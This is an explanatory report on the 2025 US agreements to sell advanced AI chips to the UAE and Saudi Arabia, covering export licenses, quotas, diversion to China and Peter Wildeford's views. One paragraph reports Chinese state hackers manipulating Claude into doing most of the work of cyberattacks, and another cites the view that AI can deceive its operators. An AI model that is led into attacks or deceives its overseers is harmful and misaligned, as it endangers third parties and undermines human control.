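# Peter Wildeford on the 2025 US AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

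## What did the United States agree with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025?

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster who heads policy work at the AI Policy Network, a group that tries to persuade both US parties to prepare for AI superintelligence. According to *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and ranks in the top 20 on Metaculus, a site where people put probabilities on future events. A forecaster's view is relevant because the Gulf chip deals depended on things nobody could know in May 2025, such as how many chips would arrive and who would end up using them.

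During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in mid-May 2025, the United States agreed, in outline, to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced AI chips and build data centers around them. Few details are public. Official statements described the Emirati deal in general terms and gave no chip numbers. The numbers people argue about come from reporters' anonymous sources and, for the Saudi deal, from a company press release.

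### Chips, compute and export controls

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell series, which includes the B200, GB200 and GB300. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and leading developers spread that work across tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model also takes chips, and more users require more of them. Compute is the computing power these chips supply.

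Because some chips are much faster than others, analysts often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025), Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, count one GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, 100,000 GB200s equal about 250,000 H100s.

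A developer short of chips has to train smaller models or wait longer for big ones, and can serve fewer customers. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil and steel because it is scarce, controlled by a few suppliers, and useful for both economic and military purposes. Some analysts consider compute no more important than talent or data, and others think it is too abundant a commodity to control, especially as AI systems become more efficient. For now, the supply figures support the scarcity view. Demand for AI compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, well ahead of efficiency gains, according to the think tank CEPA, and producers face bottlenecks including chip factories, memory, and electricity. But chips alone don't make a country an AI power, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that many would-be buyers lack the talent to train competitive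 models.

Export controls are rules that require a government license to ship certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses and can attach conditions to them. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries a year later. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) explained in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that officials worried China would get the chips through intermediaries. This is usually called diversion, which means that exported chips, or the use of them, pass to a buyer the controls are meant to exclude.

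In May 2025, a large chip purchase in Abu Dhabi required export licenses from the US government. Neither a handshake between presidents nor a signed framework removed that requirement.

### What the Biden rule would have allowed

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its terms. Eighteen close allies faced no restrictions. Most other countries, including the Gulf states, were each capped at about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the cap.

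Companies that met strict security standards could buy more chips. A company from a capped country could apply for trusted status, which would allow it to buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) used G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company at the center of the later deal, as its example of a firm that might apply. Under a separate allowance, each trusted US company could install up to 7 percent of its total compute in any one capped country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that for the largest companies this would probably have meant more than 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027.

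The Biden rule would have allowed many hundreds of thousands of chips in total to go to the Gulf, but several companies would have shared them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that a foreign company with the full 320,000 would have been about twelve months, or one generation, behind the frontier.

The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule never took effect. The Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May 2025, the day Trump landed in Saudi Arabia and two days before companies were due to start complying. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The department told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

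The formal rule changes lagged far behind. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule. The regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips that month, but BIS was enforcing it only for some destinations and for companies with parents in China and certain other countries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). With the quotas gone, the United States negotiated with each Gulf country over how much it could buy.

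### The UAE: what the governments announced

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, 1 gigawatt of it in the first phase. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would build the campus and run it in partnership with US companies. The compute would go to US hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Microsoft) and approved cloud providers, and the two governments would tighten checks on customers' identities.

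The Emirati ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the US private equity firm Silver Lake all own stakes in G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42, holds a board seat and is its largest customer, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Before that investment, G42 had agreed to divest from the Chinese company Huawei.

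In return, the UAE committed under the AI agreement to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. The data center commitment supports a wider pledge the UAE made in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advised caution about such pledges, since they often include projects already underway. The UAE did reaffirm the data center commitment in July 2026, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

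The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is four paragraphs long and contains no chip quota or list of security requirements. It includes a promise to form a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the agreement. Senior officials held what the State Department called the first interagency working group meeting on 26 March 2026, about ten months after the agreement, according to Geo News' *US, UAE deepen AI partnership despite regional tensions*.

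Two weeks after the ceremony, the Emirati ambassador in Washington named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners on the campus and gave a first target of 200 megawatts in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). He also promised regular audits and oversight by both governments.

### The UAE: what the press reported

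The widely cited figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from press reports and appears in none of these statements. Hawkins and colleagues reported for Bloomberg on 13 May, citing people familiar with the talks, that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips annually until 2027, with one fifth set aside for G42 and the rest for US companies building data centers in the country. Reuters, in a story carried by the Malay Mail (2025), cited two sources who described similar terms. They added that the arrangement might last until 2030 and that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. According to both reports, the terms could still change. Reuters' sources also said that a later working group would settle the security requirements and the definition of an advanced chip.

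The reported quota counts chips rather than computing power, which the Biden rule limited, so it allows more computing power as chips improve. Hawkins and colleagues' sources put G42's total over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, around four times what the Biden rule would have allowed it. But 100,000 chips a year for three years would be only 750,000 H100-equivalents if each chip were a GB200, which is worth 2.5 H100s. To reach a million, G42 would need either more years or more powerful chips. Reuters mentioned Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips as one possibility.

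Even the low figure would have been a lot of compute in May 2025. The world's largest AI data center at the time, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, reportedly had around 200,000 H100s. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged that if a single company had more than a million H100-equivalents by 2027, that could be enough for the world's largest AI training cluster.

The May announcements also don't make clear how G42's fifth of the chips fits with the official statement that the campus would serve US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. G42's own cloud business might count as an approved provider, or its chips might go elsewhere in the country.

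### How many chips fit in five gigawatts

The size of the campus offers a rough check on the reported quota. Lennart Heim, a RAND Corporation researcher quoted by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (2025), wrote that the campus's 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips, more than any other major AI project announced by then.

Five gigawatts divided among 2.5 million chips gives each chip 2 kilowatts, which has to cover the processor and its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment. At that rate, a year's quota of 500,000 chips would need 1 gigawatt, the capacity of the campus's first phase, and filling all 5 gigawatts would take five years of quota.

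If the deal ran from 2025 through 2027, it would bring in 1.5 million chips, which would need 3 gigawatts, and extending it through 2030 would raise the total to 3 million chips, more than the campus could power. Al Otaiba's figure of 200 megawatts for 2026 would power about 100,000 chips, a fifth of one year's quota, so the pace of construction would at first limit the campus well before the quota did. US companies could ease that limit by putting some of their chips in other Emirati data centers. The 2-kilowatt figure is specific to one chip. If a later generation drew more power, the campus could run fewer chips, but each would do more work.

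### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi arrangement was smaller, and the US government published even less about the chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) is mostly about investment and arms. For AI, it lists a $20 billion plan by the Saudi company DataVolt for data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States, and an $80 billion commitment by DataVolt and five American companies, including Google and Oracle, for technology in both countries. It does not include a number of chips or an AI agreement between the governments like the one with the UAE.

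The details about the chips come from the companies. On 13 May, NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership with Humain, a new AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's business covers data centers, cloud services and its own AI models, including Arabic ones. It planned data centers with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts and "several hundred thousand" of Nvidia's most advanced chips over five years. The first phase was a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips.

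These figures are consistent. At 2 kilowatts a chip, 500 megawatts would power 250,000 chips, or 50,000 a year over five years, a tenth of the reported Emirati quota. The first 18,000 would use about 36 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that 18,000 chips would support serious commercial AI work without threatening the American lead. They began to worry at around 400,000 H100-equivalents for Gulf companies within two years. If carried out in full, Humain's plan would reach about 625,000 H100-equivalents, at 2.5 H100s per chip, but over five years rather than two.

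Humain still needed American permission to receive the chips. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain and G42, with each company allowed the computing power of 35,000 GB300s. That was about twice the first phase announced for Humain in May and roughly a third of G42's yearly share under the reported quota.

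## What has Peter Wildeford said about the deals and about chip exports?

A search found no statement by Peter Wildeford about the Gulf chip deals, including the May 2025 announcements, the November 2025 approvals and the July 2026 rule change for the UAE, though it may have missed one. He has written about AI chips in general, and his view has implications for the Gulf, but someone could fully share it and still support the deals.

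Wildeford started his newsletter, The Power Law, in late January 2025, about three and a half months before Trump's Gulf tour. On the forum LessWrong, he described it as forecast-driven analysis of AI, national security and emerging technology, so a large sale of AI chips to Abu Dhabi was well within its scope. He also posts on Bluesky, where he was still listed at IAPS on his profile in November 2025. He later joined the AI Policy Network.

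### Compute as the new oil

On 1 September 2025, Wildeford (2025) wrote on Bluesky that calling compute "the new oil" is "cliché but true, especially geopolitically." His reasons were that demand for compute far exceeds supply, that a few places hold nearly all of it (75 percent in the United States, 15 percent in China and 5 percent in the European Union), that governments can control it because "export controls actually work", and that it is the biggest bottleneck in AI.

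The post pointed readers to *Compute is a strategic resource*, an essay in The Power Law by Erich Grunewald, who researches export controls and data center security at IAPS. Wildeford was endorsing Grunewald's argument. Of the essay's two comparisons, to oil and to steel, steel is arguably the better match, because countries find oil but have to manufacture steel and chips. The Gulf states are rich in oil but have to buy their advanced AI chips from abroad, which puts the seller in a strong position.

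Wildeford made a related point himself on 5 September, while introducing an explainer by Grunewald on how factories make AI chips. He called the chips "potentially the most complex objects humans have ever made" and noted that making one takes hundreds of steps and the shared knowledge of a handful of companies. The small number of companies is a good part of the reason export controls are possible, because a government can go a long way toward restricting AI chips by regulating a few firms instead of monitoring thousands.

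The claim about scarcity is less certain than the one about concentration. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid enormous amounts of optical fiber. Engineers then found ways to send far more data down each strand, and much of the fiber sat unused for years. A similar jump in the efficiency of AI models could leave the world with more chips than it needs. So far demand has grown faster than efficiency, but that was true of fiber for a while too. In late October 2025 Wildeford argued that AI is probably not a bubble because AI companies have revenue, demand and "paths to immense value". Those are reasons to think customers will pay for AI, but they do little to address the possibility that the work will need fewer chips.

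### Do export controls work?

Of the four reasons, "export controls actually work" matters most for the Gulf, but Wildeford didn't argue for it in the Bluesky post. He had addressed the question a few weeks earlier in *Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls*, an August 2025 essay for The Power Law. Z.ai is a Chinese developer of AI models, and Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips. Wildeford argued that loosening the controls would give up an American advantage. He rejected the claim, often made by people who want to drop the controls, that Chinese companies are getting around them anyway and the United States is losing sales for nothing.

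Decent evidence supports his view. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models impressed Western researchers in early 2025, has said that a shortage of compute severely handicaps it, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* (2025). A company that has just released a strong model has little obvious reason to exaggerate its difficulty in getting chips, though it might want to make its engineers look clever or to argue for more state support.

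In November 2025 Wildeford noted that Chinese models are difficult to benchmark. Developers may overstate their own models' scores, which is a reason to want independent tests, but independent testers may set the models up improperly and understate their scores. This matters for the argument about export controls because one way to check whether a chip shortage is hurting Chinese labs is to measure how far behind their models are. If the measured gap could be wrong in either direction, it is weak evidence without other information, such as how many chips the labs have and what they say they lack.

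In June 2025, a month after the Gulf announcements, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) proposed a reward program to help the United States overcome its "export control enforcement woes". The proposal is modeled on a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays people whose tips lead to large penalties. Grunewald opened with the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which used accounting tricks after the 2008 financial crisis to withdraw billions of dollars of its customers' funds for its own trading. Employees can often spot such misconduct when outsiders struggle to, and the same is plausibly true of a chip dealer with a false customer or a data center with a disguised tenant. Grunewald also argued for paying export whistleblowers in The Power Law, Wildeford's publication, but the proposal is Grunewald's.

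In February 2026, Grunewald argued in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that significant gaps in US export policy were helping China catch up in the fast memory that advanced AI chips need.

Wildeford's slogan that export controls "actually work" is best read as a claim that they leave China with substantially fewer good chips than it would otherwise have, even though some get through. Read that way, it is compatible with Grunewald's complaints about troubled enforcement and significant gaps in the rules. But it is also much less reassuring about any particular sale, because controls that work on average can still fail at one large site, and the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would be very large.

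### From the general view to the Gulf

Applying all this to the Gulf deals takes inference, and the inferences don't all point the same way.

If there aren't enough chips to go around, every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that some other buyer doesn't get, and that buyer might well have been American. This argument against the deals is weaker if American companies lacked the electricity or money to use more chips, because some of the chips might then have gone unused or unsold at home. Mowshowitz, who was highly critical of the deals, allowed for this possibility.

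In September 2025 Wildeford described the arrangements among OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle, all of which are G42's partners on the campus, as a "$400B+ circular financing scheme", in which the chip supplier helps to finance its own customers. He thought the financing would work only if the companies were right that bigger AI systems will keep getting better, which he thought was possible. Companies with plenty of spare cash don't usually need their suppliers to fund them. So if Wildeford's description is right, Gulf money may be worth more to American AI than critics of the deals tend to assume.

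Wildeford estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of 250 gigawatts of capacity by 2033 would cost at least $7 trillion. That comes to $28 billion a gigawatt. At that rate, the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would cost about $140 billion and provide 2 percent of the capacity Altman wants. Altman's plan may never be built at anything like that size. If it stalls, the Gulf's share of the world's compute will be larger and the deals will matter more.

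Wildeford's three concentration figures add up to 95 percent, which leaves 5 percent for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Britain, Japan, India and the rest of the world. The two Gulf states therefore had very little in September 2025. Whether the deals would change this at America's expense depends on whether the 75 percent refers to chips located in the United States or chips owned by American companies, which Wildeford doesn't specify in the post.

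The four fifths of the reported Emirati quota meant for US companies would add to the American total if chips are counted by owner, but not if they are counted by location. Wildeford's oil comparison suggests that location matters, since a host government can cut the power to a data center or seize it, no matter who owns it. But ownership matters too, because the owner normally decides which customers get to use the chips.

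The August essay opposed loosening export controls, but it was about China, and it isn't obvious that the Gulf deals loosened controls in the sense it opposed. The US dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps and agreed to sell far more chips, but the chips still needed export licenses, and the government can refuse the next shipment if the buyer breaks the conditions of the last one. Someone who believes that export controls work could see the deals as a good use of them. It is harder to see the July 2026 change that way, because it moved the UAE into the export-control category for close allies.

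The United States also loses leverage as the chips arrive, because it can then withhold only future chips and the software and repairs that keep the delivered ones running. Supporters of export controls would therefore have reason to prefer small batches with checks between them to one large approval.

Wildeford's response to a statement by OpenAI suggests he might want such checks. In November 2025 the company said that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without being able to align and control it. Wildeford welcomed the statement but worried about OpenAI's record of doing what it calls obvious, and wrote that "accountability will be key." He was writing about AI safety, not exports, but someone who distrusts a safety promise from OpenAI seems unlikely to accept a security promise from the UAE based on a framework that lists no security requirements.

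Wildeford's concern about superintelligence probably matters more here than anything he has written about trade. In September 2025 he argued that AI is "not a normal technology", since normal technology doesn't deceive its operators or develop goals that nobody gave it. If AI were normal, selling chips to the Gulf would be a lot like selling aircraft, and the main question would be how much money and goodwill the United States gets in return. Mowshowitz accused David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped negotiate the deals, of thinking roughly this way. For someone with Wildeford's view, the much more important questions are who can train the most powerful systems and whether anyone can stop them if something goes wrong. Each new country with enough compute to train such systems makes the risk harder to manage.

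How urgent this is depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were suggesting that AI could automate science within three years. Wildeford thought that was too soon and gave a 90 percent range of 4 to 20 years, or late 2029 to late 2045. He had already written in October that "we're not getting AGI in 2027", where AGI means AI that can match people at most mental work. He made both forecasts before the rapid progress of 2026, which makes the early end of the range look more plausible, and it is too early to check either forecast.

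If the range is right, most of the first chips will be old by the time AI can automate science. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a chip delivered in 2026 would be around three generations behind by late 2029. The buildings, the power supply and the habit of buying from the United States would last longer. So a forecaster with Wildeford's timelines should care less about the first 35,000 chips than about what the Gulf companies can buy in 2029 or 2030, and the reported quota may have expired by then.

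Serious misuse can happen sooner than that. On 13 November 2025, Wildeford drew attention to a case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers tricked Anthropic's model Claude into carrying out cyberattacks. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six key decisions. The hackers didn't need to smuggle chips because they could use an American company's model over the internet. The case is a reason to ask who the Gulf data centers' customers are, as well as where the chips are.

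Wildeford's approach to forecasting would also have given him reason to expect delays and fewer chips than the press reported. A September 2025 interview about his methods, which he shared on Bluesky, was titled "Nothing Ever Happens", a forecasters' joke about how often dramatic predictions come to nothing. Betting on delays would have been right for the first few months. License approvals moved slowly, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, and the Commerce Department didn't authorize G42's 35,000 chips until November 2025. However, no Wildeford forecast of Gulf chip deliveries is on record, so he can't be credited with predicting the delays.

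## Could the chips or their computing power reach China, and what was done to prevent it?

A Chinese company that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still benefit from the ones in the Gulf. Someone could ship the chips on to China, or the company could rent time on them over the internet. A thief could also copy a trained AI model from a Gulf data center, which would save the company the cost of training one. A safeguard against one of these routes may not block the others, and the two sides in May 2025 were often talking about different routes.

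### Smuggled chips

Smuggling often starts with a legal sale. A dealer or small cloud company outside China buys servers, gives a plausible address for them, and then resells them or moves them through other countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts.

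That comes to about $30,000 a chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would have held only about 450 chips. Experts cited in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* estimated that smugglers had moved far more, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The true number is probably far above what investigators can document, since smugglers try not to leave records, but the high estimate is uncertain. Some individual cases are large. In November 2026 a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, as is common, that's more than 7,000 chips.

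Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the case with the clearest lessons for the Gulf. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's data centers saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, far fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. But it declined to say whether the chips in storage made up the difference, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

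Later evidence makes Nvidia's assurance look doubtful. An anonymous official said Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks but no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The official said investigators believed that much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. In late November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Megaspeed says it takes export controls seriously and cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips (CNA, 2026, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*).

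Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 over a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegations. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

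The investigations matter more for the Gulf than the resignation does. Ma (2026) reported in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* that the Justice Department is examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products into China, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission is looking at whether Nvidia misled investors about the risk of diversion. If Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed prove wrong, its assurances about customers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh will be less credible too.

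None of these smuggling cases involved the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but that is only mildly reassuring because the Gulf companies had few chips to divert. According to Just Security, only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before July 2026. A better reason for optimism is that G42 has a lot to lose. A small dealer can close and reopen under another name, but G42 wants hundreds of thousands more chips from the same supplier and runs its main site, a huge campus, with American partners.

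The main safeguards against smuggling are export licenses, which tie chips to a named buyer and place, and inspections to check that the chips are still there. The incentive to smuggle depends partly on what China can buy legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. But Trump had said he would not approve Blackwell chips, the kind the Gulf companies are getting, for China.

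### Rented computing power

With remote access, the chips stay where they are. A customer opens an account with a cloud company, uploads data and code, trains a model on the company's chips and downloads the result. A Chinese firm could do this openly or through a subsidiary with a local address. It would have less control than an owner, because the cloud company could cut it off, but that may not matter much for a training run of a few months.

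The law on renting out chips is less clear than the law on smuggling them, because export controls mainly cover shipments of goods, and a cloud company that rents out a chip doesn't ship it anywhere. The New York Times described Chinese companies' use of vast data centers in Southeast Asia as "a legal gray area". In May 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to export advanced chips to any company with headquarters in China, even if the recipient is in the UAE, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. That makes it hard for a Chinese company to fill its own data center in Abu Dhabi with Nvidia chips, but it doesn't obviously stop the company from renting chips that another company owns.

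Renting is probably the most likely way for Gulf compute to reach China. Chinese developers are short of chips, renting is legally safer than smuggling, and a data center owner with idle chips has a commercial reason not to look too closely at its customers. But there is no good public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, and no documented case of a Chinese company training a large model on G42's chips.

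The obvious safeguard is to check who the customers are and who owns them, which the two governments promised to do in May 2025. A shell company with a respectable local director could pass a basic check. But training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks, so a cloud company could catch most of the worrying cases by closely checking its few biggest customers. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips at a time, so small customers doing that would be much harder to spot. The Chinese hackers in the Claude case that Wildeford drew attention to had this kind of access.

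### Stolen model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. They are very expensive to produce but fit on a few storage drives. If an American company runs its best model in Abu Dhabi, it has to put the weights on machines there, where a hacker or a bribed employee could copy them. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

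There is no known case of anyone stealing model weights from a Gulf data center, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a competent thief would hide the theft and the victim might never notice. SemiAnalysis, which defended the deals, raised the risk of theft and thought the industry could manage it with several layers of defense and regular attempts by friendly hackers to break in. That seems plausible for ordinary criminals but less convincing for a foreign intelligence service with years to try, though such a service could also attack data centers in Virginia or Texas.

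The usual defenses against theft are encryption, strict limits on which employees can access the machines, and monitoring for large outgoing transfers. A stronger defense is for the developer to keep its most capable models out of the region. The American companies at the campus could run older models for local customers and lose less if a theft occurred, but the campus would then be less useful to them.

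### G42's record with China

Each of these risks depends on who runs the data center, and much of the suspicion of G42 comes from its history. The company used Huawei equipment, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid testing, and held a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, through an investment fund. In late 2023 the American press reported that US intelligence agencies had warned that American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. The evidence behind those warnings is classified, so outsiders can't judge how strong it was.

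G42 then sided with the United States and agreed to remove Chinese hardware. In early 2024 it said it had sold its Chinese holdings, and Microsoft invested in it that April. Supporters of the chip deals can fairly call this a success, because the United States had something G42 wanted and used it to get G42 away from Huawei.

But selling shares and replacing equipment doesn't end every relationship. A Chinese company that wants compute in Abu Dhabi needs a willing seller, whether or not that seller owns ByteDance stock. After the divestment, Just Security reported that members of Congress were still repeating intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. It also suggested that G42's reported ties to Huawei may have contributed to the State Department's hesitation over the chips.

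### Can inspectors just count the racks?

In May 2025, David Sacks of the White House said that diversion would be easy to detect because someone could visit a data center and count the server racks. Mowshowitz, who found this terrifying, replied that an operator could swap real chips for dummies, and that counting racks does nothing about remote access, which he thought much more likely than smuggling.

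Sacks had a point about large-scale smuggling. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 chips and weigh more than a ton. G42's first 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks, which one person could count in a day. According to Just Security, that many chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, so electricity use would probably drop noticeably if a large share disappeared.

Inspectors can't confirm that chips are present just by counting racks. In Indonesia, the police found racks that had no chips in them and seemed never to have been unpacked. Someone who had only counted the racks might have missed this. A visit can work if inspectors open the racks, check serial numbers against the export records and come back without warning. That is still fairly easy, and Sacks could have said so, but Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed seem to have achieved less.

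Mowshowitz tried to quantify the risk by asking o3, an OpenAI model, what share of its chips G42 might divert if rack counting were the only protection. The model's 90 percent range was 5 to 50 percent. Since G42 was to receive a fifth of the Emirati chips, Mowshowitz took this to mean 1 to 10 percent of the total, or 5,000 to 50,000 chips a year under the reported quota. Such a wide range from a language model is very weak evidence, and the estimate assumes a security regime that nobody had formally proposed.

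Mowshowitz was right about remote access. Every rack can be in place and full of genuine chips while a company in Shenzhen uses them remotely. Sacks called the worry about diversion a fake argument, which only makes sense if diversion means physically moving the chips.

Mowshowitz also accepted that strong enough terms could answer much of the objection. The location of the chips would matter less if Americans controlled and monitored the data centers at least as closely as data centers in the US. Sacks urged critics to read the fine print, but the governments hadn't published any.

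### The first licenses

In autumn 2025, Microsoft announced a US license to send advanced chips to the UAE about two weeks before G42 got its own approval, according to Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025). Licensing Microsoft was the easier decision because it is an American company, far more exposed to US prosecution than G42, and already checks its customers around the world.

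On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain. It required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The department didn't publish the requirements. But Just Security reported that export licenses had limited Chinese remote access to data centers in the UAE, so the administration took the problem more seriously in private than Sacks had in public.

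G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. Morgan Lewis, without naming companies, noted that certain Emirati firms had built systems to meet American requirements for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion. It expected these systems to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. A system like this could be very good, but without published audits the public has to trust what the two governments and the company say about it.

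Just Security pointed out that the approvals came after G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, had paid half a billion dollars for a stake in a cryptocurrency firm that the Trump family started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The timing makes secret security conditions harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals.

### What changed in July 2026

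On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export-control category for close allies. Normally that would have ended the chip license requirement for the whole country, but BIS kept it and exempted a list of approved buyers. The list in the Federal Register includes UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

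The law firm Morgan Lewis stressed that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced chips to the UAE, while an analysis in Just Security described "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. Both descriptions are accurate, because ordinary Emirati companies still need a license but G42, which had been the main concern, no longer does.

The loss of the license matters because the license contained the conditions. Just Security argued that the change removed the limits on Chinese remote access and would leave the US government with less visibility and legal authority to protect model weights. It found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return.

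Several safeguards did survive:

- The company that receives the chips and all of their end users must be on the approved list. G42 can't pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a license, and sending them on to China would still be illegal.
- Other American rules still restrict exports for particular uses and users, such as weapons programs and foreign military intelligence. Under these rules a company can't avoid liability by looking away, because the legal definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation.
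- BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE.
- The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two firms haven't become US companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

The first of these may restrict less than it seems to. A cloud customer is an end user in the everyday sense, but the rule doesn't mention remote access, and lawyers could argue that G42 is the end user of chips it owns and operates. If they are right, a Chinese customer of G42 wouldn't count as an end user.

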